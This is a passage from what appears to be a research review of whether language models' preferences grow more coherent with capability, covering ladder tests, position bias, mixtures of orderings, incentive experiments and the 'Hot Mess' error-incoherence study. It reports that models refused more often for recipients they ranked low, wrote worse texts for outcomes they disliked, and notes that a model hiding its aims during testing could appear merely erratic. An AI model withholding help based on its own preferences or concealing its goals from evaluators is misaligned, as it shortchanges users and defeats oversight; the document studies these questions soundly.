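where D is the change in the logarithm of the odds. No change gives a score of 1, while a shift from 3 to 1 to even odds gives 2/(1 + 3) = 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.122 for Gemma 4 31B, equivalent to a roughly 15-fold change in the odds, to 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B. The larger model also did worse in two same-generation pairs: Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.763, and Qwen3 14B scored 0.322 against 0.644 for Qwen3 8B.

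The measure gives worse scores to models with sharper preferences, so the worse scores of larger models don't necessarily mean that they are less coherent. A one-point rise in expected return moves Gemma 4's log odds by about 1.48 and Llama 3.1 8B's by only 0.039. Converted to points of return, the effect of adding the third option is about 1.8 points for Gemma and 4.1 for Llama. This conversion is rough because the published scores are averages, but it reverses the order of the two models. Buchanan and Foster also find that the ranking of the options stays relatively stable while the strength of preference changes.

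### Why these results can all hold

The tests measure different properties, so the same chooser can do well on one and badly on another. A chooser with a strict ranking and a 10% random error rate would have a cycle in only 9% of sets of three. But to pass a ladder once, it has to get seven comparisons nearly right, which it would do only about 54% to 60% of the time. That is close to the 59.5% average that Ajayi and colleagues present as evidence of significant incoherence. Their result is therefore compatible with choices that mostly follow one ranking, but not with choices that always do.

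The tests also treat position bias differently. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, which randomize the order of the options, a model that always answers "A" would produce cycles as often as random choice would. The same model would get a perfect score on the ladders, and Buchanan and Foster's correction would leave it with no preferences to test. A decline in position bias could therefore improve Wang and colleagues' result without improving the others. Position bias doesn't explain Llama 3.1 8B's high ladder score, however, because 81.5% of that model's curves had a significant upward trend.

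The subject of the choice also matters. Chawla and colleagues measured how far models' choice probabilities fall short of what a single noisy ranking requires, beyond the shortfall expected by chance. On which of two cities has more people, this excess shortfall was 3 percentage points for Qwen 2.5 14B and almost zero for the newer Qwen 3.6 35B. On whom a runaway car should hit, it rose from 3.9 points in the older Qwen model to 8.6 in the newer one. In Google's Gemma family, the excess on the moral question fell, from 8.6 points in Gemma 3 12B to 3.3 in Gemma 4 31B. Better knowledge can make factual rankings more consistent, but the results from these two families don't clearly show that moral rankings become more consistent too.

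Even the format of the question can change the result. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, tested the same models on 15 outcomes that concerned the model itself, such as shutdown or losing its memory between conversations. Each outcome was presented in five formats, including a forced choice, a direct request for an exchange rate, and a game in which the model decides how much of something unwanted it will accept to earn points. Of the variation between models' rankings, 87.6% depended on the format and only 12.4% held across formats. In simulated data with no format effect, the format's share rarely exceeded 36.5%.

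Hung's analysis covers only five models because three others, including Claude, gave too few usable answers. It examines which outcomes models prefer, not how coherent their preferences are, and it leaves out whatever the models have in common. Still, if changing the format can reorder a model's preferences this much, studies that use different formats may well give different results about which models are most coherent.

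### Reasoning and distillation

Another problem with Wang and colleagues' trend is that the more capable models in their list are also more likely to have a reasoning mode. The six models with the lowest scores on the capability index don't reason before answering, while the six with the highest scores all can. Across the 20 models, the correlation between having a reasoning mode and the index is about 0.55. Wang and colleagues split one of their other trends by reasoning mode, but report the coherence trend only for all the models together.

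Reasoning models also show much less position bias. On the occupational tasks, the bias averaged 101 Elo points for reasoning models and 417 for non-reasoning models. The position filter removed six models from the Quora analysis, all of them non-reasoning, and seven from the occupational analysis, six of them non-reasoning. The filtered samples therefore consist mostly of reasoning models. The trend is weaker in these samples, as would be expected if reasoning explained part of the original trend.

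Reasoning can't be the whole explanation, since the 2025 study found its trend without any reasoning models. Developers also use reasoning to make models more capable, so future models will probably have it. But adding reasoning may give only a one-off increase in coherence. Once every model reasons, the trend would continue only if further gains in capability raised coherence in some other way.

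Distillation, which means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one, complicates Ajayi and colleagues' results. They suggest that it might make a model's values more coherent, which would explain why GPT-5.4 Mini beats the standard model. This is a conjecture, because they had no pair of models that differed only in whether the developer had used distillation. Nano's score of 25.3% without reasoning also counts against a simple version of the conjecture, if OpenAI made Nano the same way as Mini.

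Distillation makes the lack of a size trend hard to interpret whether or not the conjecture is right. A small model trained to imitate a large one may inherit preferences that only the large one could have developed, in which case its high score would partly reflect the large model's scale. Even a comparison within a single series is a fair test of size only if none of the models was distilled from another.

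### Later evidence

Nobody seems to have repeated either the task choices or the ladders with a new set of models. The closest thing to a replication is a 2026 study by Ren and colleagues. They fitted utilities to models' choices about conversations, such as comforting a distressed user or doing routine clerical work, instead of hypothetical states of the world. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026), a review of evidence on whether models have anything like good or bad feelings, reports that the coherence of these utilities appeared to increase with scale. Like the results of Wang and colleagues, this extends the original trend to a new kind of choice but doesn't test it more strictly.

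Another review, *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026), concludes that coherence improves with scale, but cites Ajayi and colleagues to show that capable models are still sometimes incoherent. It also describes a separate cause of improvement, which is that researchers now train models directly for consistency, for instance to behave the same way when two prompts differ only in an irrelevant detail. If developers adopt this training widely, it could raise newer models' scores on all of these tests, regardless of how greater capability affects coherence.

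## Could coherence scores rise without values becoming firmer?

Every measure of preference coherence starts from a model's answers, which depend on random variation between attempts, the order of the options, and how well the model understands them, as well as on its preferences. If a newer model's answers vary less between attempts or depend less on order, or if it understands the options better, its coherence score can rise while its underlying ranking of the options stays the same.

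### Sharper choices

Suppose a model's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, and outcomes A, B and C have scores of 1, 0.5 and 0. The model then chooses A over B about 62% of the time, B over C equally often, and A over C about 73% of the time. If it answers once for each pair, the chance of getting A over B, B over C and C over A is

0.62 × 0.62 × 0.27 ≈ 0.104

The reverse cycle is equally likely, so the model produces a cycle about 21% of the time. Random choice would give 25%.

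If every score is multiplied by 5, the ranking stays the same and B is still exactly halfway between A and C. But the three win rates rise to about 92%, 92% and 99%, and the chance of a cycle falls to about 1%. Average confidence, the 2025 study's proxy for completeness, rises from 66% to 95%. Accuracy on held-out pairs can improve too. At a win rate of 62%, the higher-scoring outcome gets a clear majority of 20 answers only about four times in five, but at 92% it almost always does.

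An experimenter can produce this change without touching the network. Buchanan and Foster prove in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* that the rule a language model uses to pick its next token is exactly a random utility model:

U = u + τε

Here u is the raw score the network gives to an answer such as "A", ε is random noise from a fixed distribution, and τ is the temperature. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.2 has the same effect on choices as multiplying every score by 5.

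Mazeika and colleagues used a temperature of 1 for most of their experiments, so the temperature setting probably didn't create their trend. But a newer model could assign larger raw scores to the same ranking, which would affect its choices in the same way as a lower temperature. Their finding that utilities at different temperatures correlate above 0.99 doesn't rule this out, because multiplying a set of scores by 5 leaves its correlation with the original at 1.

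The sharper model has firmer values in one sense, since its choices are easier to predict, but it hasn't resolved any conflict between the things it values. Sharpening also can't easily explain everything in the 2025 study. It keeps the relative distances between outcomes fixed, so a lottery wrongly placed between its prizes would stay wrongly placed. The better fit of lotteries in more capable models therefore needs another explanation, though less noisy estimates may contribute.

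### Weaker position bias

The sharper model, with scores of 5, 2.5 and 0, produces a cycle 1% of the time if it sees each pair once, in random order. Adding a position bias of 257 to 1 in favour of the first option raises this to about 24% without changing what the model values. Wang and colleagues measured a bias of this size in Llama 3.3 70B on professional tasks.

Averaging over the two orders recovers the ranking but not the strength of the preference. In this example, A beats B in only 52% of the averaged answers, compared with 92% without bias, so a model with a strong preference looks almost indifferent.

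Bias of this kind weakens as models grow. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moving the correct answer to a different position changed Qwen3 1.7B's multiple-choice results considerably, and Qwen3 32B's much less. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) studied language models that compare the quality of other models' answers, and found that stronger position bias made their verdicts less transitive.

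The ideal test would compare coherence with an independent measure of the underlying ranking. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) comes close, although its models judged texts rather than choosing between outcomes. Six small models compared 200 school texts for ease of reading, and the researchers compared their rankings with one based on teachers' judgments. When the order of the texts was reversed, Gemma 3 4B kept its verdict only 22% of the time, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4 Nano. Gemma also violated transitivity in 27% of sets of three texts, against about 11% for Nano. Yet the two models' rankings matched the teachers' almost equally well, with correlations of 0.68 and 0.69.

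Across all the models and two sets of texts, transitivity violations had a correlation of 0.93 with these reversals. No model produced a measurable number of strict cycles. Most violations had the form "A ties with B, B ties with C, but A beats C", where a tie means that the verdict flipped when the two texts swapped order. Larger models in a family generally had fewer violations, but they didn't always rank the texts better. On student essays, Ministral 3 14B had about half as many violations as the 3B version and matched the human grades no better.

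Mazeika and colleagues interpret position bias as indifference. If they are right, a decline in the bias is a real change in preferences, because the model has fewer ties. Brocai and Becker's data partly support this interpretation, since most reversals involved texts that people had rated as close. But Gemma 3 4B also reversed more than half of its verdicts on the texts that people had rated furthest apart. Its averaged answers still ranked the texts well, so the bias must have been hiding distinctions that the model could make.

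This objection casts doubt on the trend itself, because it gives a reason to think that the scores understate how orderly weak models' preferences are. It also fits the weaker correlations that Wang and colleagues found after removing the most biased models.

### Better comprehension

A model that understands the options better will compare almost anything more consistently, including things that have nothing to do with values. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked ten models with 1 to 32 billion parameters questions such as which of two rivers is longer or which of two cities has more people. They asked about each pair using six wordings and both orders. Separately, they asked each model for the underlying numbers, such as each river's length.

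The smallest models' comparisons were barely better than chance, and accuracy rose with size. More accurate numbers don't fully explain this rise. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B gave more accurate numbers than some much bigger models but compared less accurately. Small models often chose by the order of the options or by which one was more famous, instead of using their own numbers. The 32B models were more likely to use their own numbers when those numbers were reliable. Asking the models to write out their reasoning narrowed the gap between sizes.

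A small model might contain a fairly stable ranking of outcomes but fail to use it when comparing two of them. A larger model with the same ranking would use it more often and so score higher on coherence. The linear probes in the 2025 study don't rule this out. A larger network gives a probe more activations to work with and usually represents information better, so probes for many quantities should improve with size.

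Factual comparisons are therefore a necessary control. If the same models' rankings of city populations become more consistent at the same rate as their rankings of outcomes, the trend provides little evidence about values in particular. The control is imperfect because, unlike values, facts have correct answers that push all good models towards one ranking. Mazeika and colleagues report no such comparison.

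Comprehension and values are also hard to separate completely. One of the outcomes in the 2025 study is a national carbon tax, and a model that has no concept of a carbon tax can hardly have a settled view of one. Some of the gain from better comprehension may therefore come from models forming new preferences. So even if the objection is right, coherence still rises, but the cause is uncertain.

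### Forced choice and indifference

A model that must answer "A" or "B" will pick one even when it has no preference. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) let 24 models also answer "equal preference" or "depends" when they compared values such as truthfulness and privacy. Depending on the model, 48% to 100% of the answers were one of these two added options.

"Depends" is a sensible reply to whether truthfulness matters more than privacy, so these rates may not carry over to concrete outcomes. But forced answers clearly include many weak ones. When the researchers ranked each model's values using only the comparisons where it stated a preference without being forced to, the ranking matched the model's forced choices in written dilemmas much more closely. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7.

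Critics of the 2025 study made a similar argument soon after its release. They said that a person who found the question misguided might still tick a box if they had to, and that the tick would be weak evidence of what they would do in a real situation. Mazeika and colleagues respond in an appendix that their method already allows for indifference, because averaging over both orders of presentation leads the random utility model to give the two outcomes similar scores.

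This is a good answer to the claim that indifference makes the fitted utilities meaningless. It also shows that forced choice doesn't automatically inflate coherence, since a model that is indifferent in this way has lower confidence and more preference cycles.

However, the averaging only removes habits that cancel out when the options are swapped. Suppose a model has no view on two policies and always picks the one whose description sounds more cheerful. It makes the same pick in both orders, so the method records a 100% win rate and a strong preference. Its choices are also transitive if the descriptions can be ranked by cheerfulness. If more capable models apply such rules more reliably, their coherence scores will rise even if they still have no view on the policies. A stable rule for choosing counts as a preference under the minimal definition, but few people would call this one a value.

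A 50–50 split is also ambiguous, because the model could be indifferent between the two options or have no ranking of them. Slightly improving one option can distinguish these cases. If a model is exactly indifferent between a car and $3,000, adding a little money should tip the choice, whereas a model with no ranking may keep splitting 50–50 over a wide range of amounts.

GPT-4o's choices between a car and money depend on the amount, but $1,000, $3,000 and $10,000 are too far apart to reveal a range of amounts at which it answers "A" whichever option is listed first. If it did so at both $2,000 and $6,000, no utility function that gives more money a higher score could treat both amounts as exact ties with the car.

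### Several orderings in one model

Chawla and colleagues suggest that even a well-fitting ranking may be an average of several different ones. Their four sets of 50 items covered jokes, city populations, the half-lives of radioactive isotopes, and dilemmas from the Moral Machine, a project that asked people whom a runaway car should hit. The models compared every pair in each set under four wordings and in both orders, with random letters as labels.

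The condition that the models nearly always violated is called strong stochastic transitivity. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then it requires that

P(A ≻ C) ≥ max( P(A ≻ B), P(B ≻ C) )

Suppose each item has one score, with the same kind of independent noise for every item. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, then A must beat C at least 70% of the time, because the gap between A's and C's scores is the sum of the two smaller gaps. To estimate how large violations of this rule would be by chance, the researchers simulated 1,000 datasets for each case, each following a single noisy ordering.

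They then fitted a model in which each answer comes from one of up to five orderings:

P(x ≻ y) = Σ πₖ Pₖ(x ≻ y)

πₖ is the share of answers that follow ordering k, and Pₖ is a Bradley–Terry model that also allows for some coin-flip answers. Such a mixture can produce cycles even if every ordering in it is consistent. With equal shares of A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, for instance, A beats B two-thirds of the time, B beats C two-thirds of the time, and C beats A two-thirds of the time.

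The effective number of orderings accounts for their shares. Two orderings with equal shares count as 2, while a 90–10 split counts as about 1.4.

| Model | Moral Machine | City populations |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.18 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.11 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81 | 3.03 |
| Human participants | 2.57 | not tested |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 4.86 |
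| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In most cases, the mixture predicted choices on pairs left out of the fitting at least as well as a single ordering did, with the largest gains on the moral dilemmas and the half-lives. The exact number of orderings is less certain. The fit for Qwen 2.5 14B on the moral dilemmas converged poorly, and the method was less accurate on simulated data with five orderings, so DeepSeek's count of 4.89 may be less reliable. Chawla and colleagues also acknowledge that noise affecting related items together could look like several orderings.

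The city column provides part of the missing control. As with the shortfalls described earlier, the newer Qwen model is more consistent than the older one about cities but not about whom to save. The newer Gemma model, however, is more consistent than the older Gemma model about whom to save.

Gemma 4 31B looks like the best example of values becoming firmer. It consistently protects children and pregnant women and sacrifices executives and criminals, much like the most common ordering among the human participants. But its moral ranking has a correlation of only 0.06 with that of Gemma 3 12B, so its values are not a firmer version of the older model's. Its choices still violate strong stochastic transitivity by more than chance would allow. Its count on jokes is 3.12, compared with 1.00 for the older model.

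A count of 1 ordering can even reflect ignorance. OLMo 3 7B and both Gemma models have a single ordering for half-lives. Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model with no relevant knowledge may fall back on one uninformative ranking, while a model with partial knowledge produces several.

Coherence can also rise when a model that mixes several preference orderings comes to favour one of them. Suppose 60% of a model's answers follow the order A-B-C and 40% follow the reverse. Three independent answers, one for each pair, then form a cycle 24% of the time. If post-training shifts the shares to 95% and 5%, the rate falls below 5%. The model's usual answers are now more uniform, but the second ordering still exists, and a different context might bring it out. The trend towards a better fit with one utility function can still be real, but that function may summarise several sets of values in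 changing proportions.

### Disputes over what the utilities mean

Other critics accepted that the answers were consistent but objected to the conclusions drawn from them. For example, Mazeika and colleagues write that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten Christian lives for the life of one atheist. They worked out this exchange rate by asking the model which of two outcomes it preferred, with different numbers of people saved, and fitting curves to the resulting utilities. This doesn't show that the model would apply the same rate when giving advice in a war or weighting charities.

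The prompt also describes the options as "observations about the state of the world", so a model could treat them as two pieces of news rather than as outcomes it can bring about. News that a thousand people have recovered from a disease also implies that a thousand people had it. If the disease was unexpected, a model might rank that news lower without valuing the lives less.

Defenders of the study reply that hypothetical preferences still matter. Most of us would worry if someone said they hated people from a certain country, even without evidence that they would harm anyone. This is a fair point about the direction of a preference, but an exchange rate of ten to one also depends on the preference's size.

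*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt such sizes. Ford and colleagues had six models estimate what a described customer would pay for flights, apartments and hotel rooms. If the customer would pay $300 for one flight and $400 for another, switching to the second should be worth $100 when the listed prices are equal. But the models' estimates for single options and for switching disagreed by large amounts, and no single set of dollar values could reproduce them. Ford and colleagues also point out that a transitive order doesn't guarantee coherent magnitudes. The result bears only indirectly on a model's own preferences, since the models were estimating someone else's. In either case, though, cycle counts and held-out accuracy wouldn't detect this kind of inconsistency.

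These objections limit what the trend means but don't weaken it, because more capable models' answers could become more consistent with each other even if the fitted numbers are not real exchange rates. Coherence gains from reduced position bias and better comprehension are a bigger problem for extrapolation, because they stop once a model has no position bias and understands every option.

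## Does coherence in answers carry over to action?

A model can rank outcomes coherently without the ranking affecting anything else it does. Mazeika and colleagues found that rankings from forced choices also predict free-text answers, and Wang and colleagues had models carry out the tasks they chose. Neither study tested whether a model works harder for an outcome it ranks highly, or whether it behaves consistently over a long task. Other experiments from 2026 did, and their results support the idea of settled values less than the forced choices do.

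### Offering models the outcomes they prefer

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tests whether seven models write better when good work earns an outcome they prefer. Zhou and Ackerman first fitted Thurstonian utilities to each model's forced choices in four areas: saving people of different religions, saving people of different nationalities, saving animals of different species, and enacting political policies. The fits predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and the worst of the 28 predicted 88.9%. The models also almost always preferred saving more members of a group to saving fewer. These preferences are coherent by the standards of the 2025 study.

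Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident postmortems (reports on why a technical system failed) and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's text won. Each model wrote its texts in pairs, from prompts that differed only in the outcome, which came from the top third of that model's own ranking in one prompt and the bottom third in the other. A panel of three other language models picked the better text in each pair without seeing the outcomes.

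If the preferences worked as incentives, the texts written for high-ranked outcomes should have won more often. They won 51.2% of the comparisons that had a winner, indistinguishable from chance, and no combination of model and task showed a reliable advantage. The panel tied on more than half of the 8,400 pairs, so counting each tie as half a win would bring the figure closer to 50%.

Zhou and Ackerman ran several other comparisons on the same writing tasks. The last column of the table gives the share of 59 text features, such as length and depth of argument, that moved in the direction the judges favoured. These figures come from a companion post, *Do LLMs have desires*.

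| The two prompts compared | Win rate of the first | 95% interval | Features that moved the favoured way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plea for maximum effort vs no plea | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% | 88.1% |
| "World-class" writer vs "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% | 66.1% |
| High-ranked outcome vs low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% | 52.5% |
| High-ranked outcome vs children's hospital | 48.6% | 45.7–51.4% | not reported |
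| Harmful outcome vs no outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% | 40.7% |

These controls make the null result informative. A win rate near 50% could also occur if the judges couldn't tell good texts from bad ones, or if the models were already writing as well as they could. In the effort comparison, both prompts promised the same outcome, healthcare at a children's hospital, but only one ended with a plea for maximum effort. The plea had a reliable effect in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, so the models had room to improve and the judges could detect the improvement. Promising high-ranked outcomes didn't produce better texts than the version without the plea.

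The models probably did not ignore the sentence about the sponsor. When the prompt offered a harmful outcome, such as research on bioweapons, they wrote worse texts than when it offered nothing, even after the researchers had removed refusals.

The size of the rewards doesn't seem to be the problem either. If it were, the win rate should rise with the gap in utility between the two outcomes, but each extra unit of utility multiplied the odds of a win by only 1.03 (95% interval 0.93 to 1.14). Texts written to save 1,000 human lives were no better than texts written for no reward. Letting the models reason before writing their essays didn't change the result.

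One possible exception is the tenth of pairs with the largest utility gaps, where the high-ranked side won 57.3% of the time. *Do LLMs have desires* attributes this entirely to the political policies, where the models seem to have written worse texts for policies they ranked very low. So a strong aversion may affect a model's work even where a strong preference doesn't. But post-training probably creates many of these aversions directly, so the effect isn't clear evidence that a general ranking of outcomes drives behaviour.

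### Effort and choice

A plea for effort is an instruction, which models are trained to follow, so the effort comparison shows that the texts could have been better but not that a model's preferences could have improved them. The prompts also told the models to focus solely on the topic, which a model could take as a reason to ignore the sponsor. Finally, the interval for the main result allows a small effect, with the high-ranked side winning up to about 54% of decided comparisons.

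A commenter on the companion post suggested that the models could tell the competition was fake. The reply was that harmful outcomes had changed the quality of the texts in the same setting, and that the models' written reasoning rarely showed suspicion. This is reasonable, but a model might avoid helping with bioweapons even in a scenario it thinks is fictional.

I think the most important limitation is that effort is only one of the things a preference can affect.

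A model's preference ranking might determine which plan it picks without affecting how well it writes an essay. Similarly, a surgeon may hope that one patient in particular survives and still operate with equal care on everyone. That preference would show only when the surgeon had to decide whom to treat first. Zhou and Ackerman show that these preferences have little or no value as incentives in their tasks, but this doesn't show that the preferences have no influence on behaviour.

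### Advice, refusals and test scores

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) measured how five leading models from two unnamed providers ranked 72 possible donation recipients. They then tested in separate conversations whether the rankings predicted the models' choices and performance, without telling the models to act on any preference.

The models' preference rankings closely predicted their advice. When a simulated user asked which of two recipients to donate to, the models' recommendations had rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.98 with their preferences. When the user wanted to divide $100,000 among 36 recipients, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.91. However, asking which recipient a user should support is close to asking which one the model prefers. The prompt also acknowledged that the decision was subjective, which may have encouraged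 the models to give their own view.

Refusals are more revealing because nobody asked the models to express a preference by refusing. All five models refused more often when the question involved recipients they ranked low, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83, so a user who asked about one of those recipients would get less help without knowing why.

Slama and colleagues tested whether preferences affect performance using BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. The prompt said that correct answers would help the user win money for a particular recipient. Two models were slightly more accurate when they ranked the recipient highly, one showed the opposite pattern, and two showed no significant relationship. Even in the clearest case, accuracy rose only from 88.9% for the least preferred recipients to 89.5% for the most preferred. Preferences had no significant effect on two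 sets of longer tasks that required tools, but the researchers warn that they ran too few trials to detect a small effect.

Slama and colleagues offer two explanations for the weak effects on performance, with different implications for future models. Training for helpfulness may suppress preferences that would otherwise affect the work. If so, those preferences could reappear in ambiguous situations or in models with less of that training. Or the rankings may be shallow associations learned from text, which are consistent but have little influence on behaviour. They lean towards the second explanation for their results, but leave open whether preference-driven action grows with scale as coherence does, which a trend in coherence alone can't show.

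Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) report a stronger link in *Motivation in Large Language Models*. They asked five older models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, to rate how motivated they were to do various tasks on a scale from 0 to 100. In separate sessions, the models tended to choose the tasks they had rated higher, and their ratings correlated with the quality of their work (0.33 to 0.41). But because quality was compared across different tasks, the correlation could reflect accurate forecasts of performance instead of motivation. For example, a model might give counting to a billion a low rating because it predicts it will do it badly.

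A second experiment by Nahum and colleagues avoids this problem by adding a sentence to the same task. Promising $1,000 for success made models more likely to choose a task but didn't consistently improve their work on it. Telling them that the task was meaningless made their work worse. These results fit the other two studies quite well. A model's preferences can affect which option it chooses or recommends, but rewards don't reliably improve its work on a task it has already been given.

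### Preferences inferred from decisions

Researchers can infer a model's preferences by finding those that best explain its decisions, instead of asking it to rank outcomes. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) did this with simplified medical cases in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*. The model could diagnose an illness, rule it out or defer the decision. The researchers separately asked it how likely the illness was, then estimated how heavily its decisions weighed each kind of mistake. They call the results revealed preferences in the economist's looser sense, since no real patient was involved.

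Suppose the penalty is 1 for a false alarm, 4 for a missed illness and 0.5 for deferring. If the chance of illness is 30%, the expected penalty is 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 for diagnosing it, 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 for ruling it out and 0.5 for deferring, so the model should defer. At 60%, the expected penalties are 0.4, 2.4 and 0.5, so it should diagnose the illness. A model whose decisions follow these calculations behaves as if it had these preferences, regardless of its stated preferences.

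| Model | Decisions matching the inferred costs | Decisions matching the model's own general account | Match when given its own probability estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 82.2% | 24.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 74.6% | 58.0% | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.1% | 41.2% | 94.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61.3% | 54.8% | 85.0% |

The first column suggests moderate coherence but may overstate it. In some settings the models nearly always deferred, and a cost function that assigns no cost to deferring would predict nearly all of those decisions. A high match can therefore come from either a fixed habit or careful weighing of costs. More reasoning didn't improve GPT-5's match until the prompt included a probability, and then every decision matched.

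Adding the probability also changed the preferences the researchers inferred, because the models began to act as if deferring were more costly. So the same model can be highly coherent within one prompt and have different preferences in another. When Yamin and colleagues told the models which costs to use, the models' decisions usually moved in the right direction, but often by too little or too much. The costs the models reported were poor predictors of their decisions, which is a problem for any study that relies on stated preferences.

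*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar gap in games with other players. In separate tests of their preferences, the models gave considerable weight to their partner's payoff and to the environment, but their moves in the games implied less concern for both.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Even if a ranking guides a model's choices, the model also has to act on it consistently over a long task. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) studies this through the ways models fail. A model that repeatedly makes the same mistake might be pursuing the wrong goal, while one that fails differently each time looks more like a "hot mess", slang for someone chaotic and self-defeating.

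They ran each model on the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split its error into two parts:

Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias² measures how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much its answers differ between attempts. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

Error-incoherence = Variance / Error

Suppose an older model has a bias term of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10. Its error is 0.40, and its error-incoherence is 0.10 / 0.40 = 25%. A newer model has a bias term of 0.04 and a variance of 0.06, so its error is 0.10 and its error-incoherence is 60%. The newer model has lower error and varies less between attempts, but it scores as more incoherent because the bias term fell proportionally more than the variance.

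Error-incoherence is closely tied to accuracy, as an example with one question shows. Suppose a model gives the right answer with probability q and otherwise always gives the same wrong one. With squared error, which Hägele and colleagues use as one of their measures, the bias term is 2(1 − q)² and the variance is 2q(1 − q). The total error is their sum, 2(1 − q). Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the total error, which equals q. If the model's accuracy on this question rises from 10% to 60%, its error-incoherence also rises from 10% to 60%.

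### Longer reasoning

The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 series. The tasks included science questions (GPQA), general knowledge (MMLU), repairs to real software (SWE-bench), and safety questions, such as whether a model would accept being shut down.

Hägele and colleagues' most consistent finding is that error-incoherence rises with the length of a model's reasoning or the number of actions it takes. Harder questions usually come with longer reasoning, so difficulty alone could explain the trend. To check, they split the attempts at each question at the median reasoning length. Accuracy was similar in both groups, but the longer attempts had much higher error-incoherence.

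Length itself may not cause the inconsistency, since a model may reason for longer on attempts where it has already become confused. When the researchers instead used a setting that allows more reasoning, accuracy rose and error-incoherence fell slightly in all the models except Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers also reduced the variance, but an agent usually can't average its actions because it can't undo them and start again.

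The result most relevant to values comes from open-ended versions of the safety questions. These have no single correct wording, so the researchers converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how much the answers varied. They varied more as the reasoning got longer. Sonnet 4 gave a different response to a question about being disconnected on nearly every attempt. Some of this variation could be differences in emphasis, but it is hard to reconcile with the model having a firm view.

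### Larger models

The relationship between error-incoherence and model size is less clear. Hägele and colleagues grouped MMLU questions by how long Qwen3 32B, the largest Qwen3 model they used, reasoned about them. Larger Qwen3 models were more accurate in every group. As model size increased, error-incoherence fell on the easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest, although the researchers describe the rise as noisy.

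The formula for a single question suggests an explanation. On a hard question, a small model may be wrong every time, while a larger one is right on some attempts, so its answers are more mixed. On an easy question, a small model is usually right and a larger one is always right, so the larger model's remaining errors come mostly from questions it consistently gets wrong. If this is what happened, the rise on hard questions could be a temporary stage that ends once models master them. But people will also give better models harder tasks, so some tasks may always be at that stage.

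Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks, with about 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Each network learned to predict the next step from the current position, then followed its own predictions for 2,048 steps. Larger networks ended up closer to the target, but bias fell faster than variance as network size increased. The researchers interpret this as learning the right objective before learning to pursue it reliably.

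The experiment cleanly tests what happens when small errors accumulate, but its task is very different from a language model choosing between outcomes. The networks always made the same prediction from the same position, so the variance comes from different starting points, not repeated attempts at one task. The training also supplied the correct objective, so the experiment can't show how a model would acquire a goal of its own.

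The study builds on a 2023 proposal by Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of its authors, that agents become less coherent as they become more intelligent. To test this, he had a small group of researchers list 60 AI models, organisms, well-known people and organisations. Five people ranked them by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. Within each category, the raters tended to judge the more intelligent entities less coherent.

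The survey measures impressions, and the coherence raters disagreed widely. One of their instructions was to consider how well a single fixed utility function could explain the entity's behaviour. This favours simple things like thermostats, which have one easily described goal, over things like large companies, which have many. A low score might therefore reflect complicated goals, or goals the raters didn't understand, rather than self-defeating behaviour.

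### The dispute over the word "coherence"

The LessWrong forum post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* argues that error-incoherence has little to do with coherence in the ordinary sense. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias term of 0.000001 would have an error-incoherence of 99.9%, even though it almost never failed. A broken model that always gave the same wrong answer would score zero, which counts as perfectly coherent. Neither score is much evidence of whether a model can pursue a goal.

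The critique also objects to the emphasis on larger models being more incoherent. Google's Gemma 3 models, for instance, became less error-incoherent with size on four of five groups of questions and slightly more error-incoherent only on the hardest group. The critique points out that a model hiding its aims during testing could look friendly but erratic, because its consistent pursuit of a different goal wouldn't appear among the measured errors. A commenter added that the best strategy is sometimes random, as in rock-paper-scissors, so a measure that treats this variation as noise would count skilled play as incoherence.

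In the same discussion, David Johnston defended the study's relevance by arguing that a highly competent system with the wrong goal should usually fail in the same direction, because it would be able to achieve that goal. The finding that failures mostly vary in direction is therefore some evidence against this kind of system, although Johnston considered it extremely weak evidence about much more capable AI. This seems the right way to read the result for models that aren't concealing anything, but it doesn't help with models that are.

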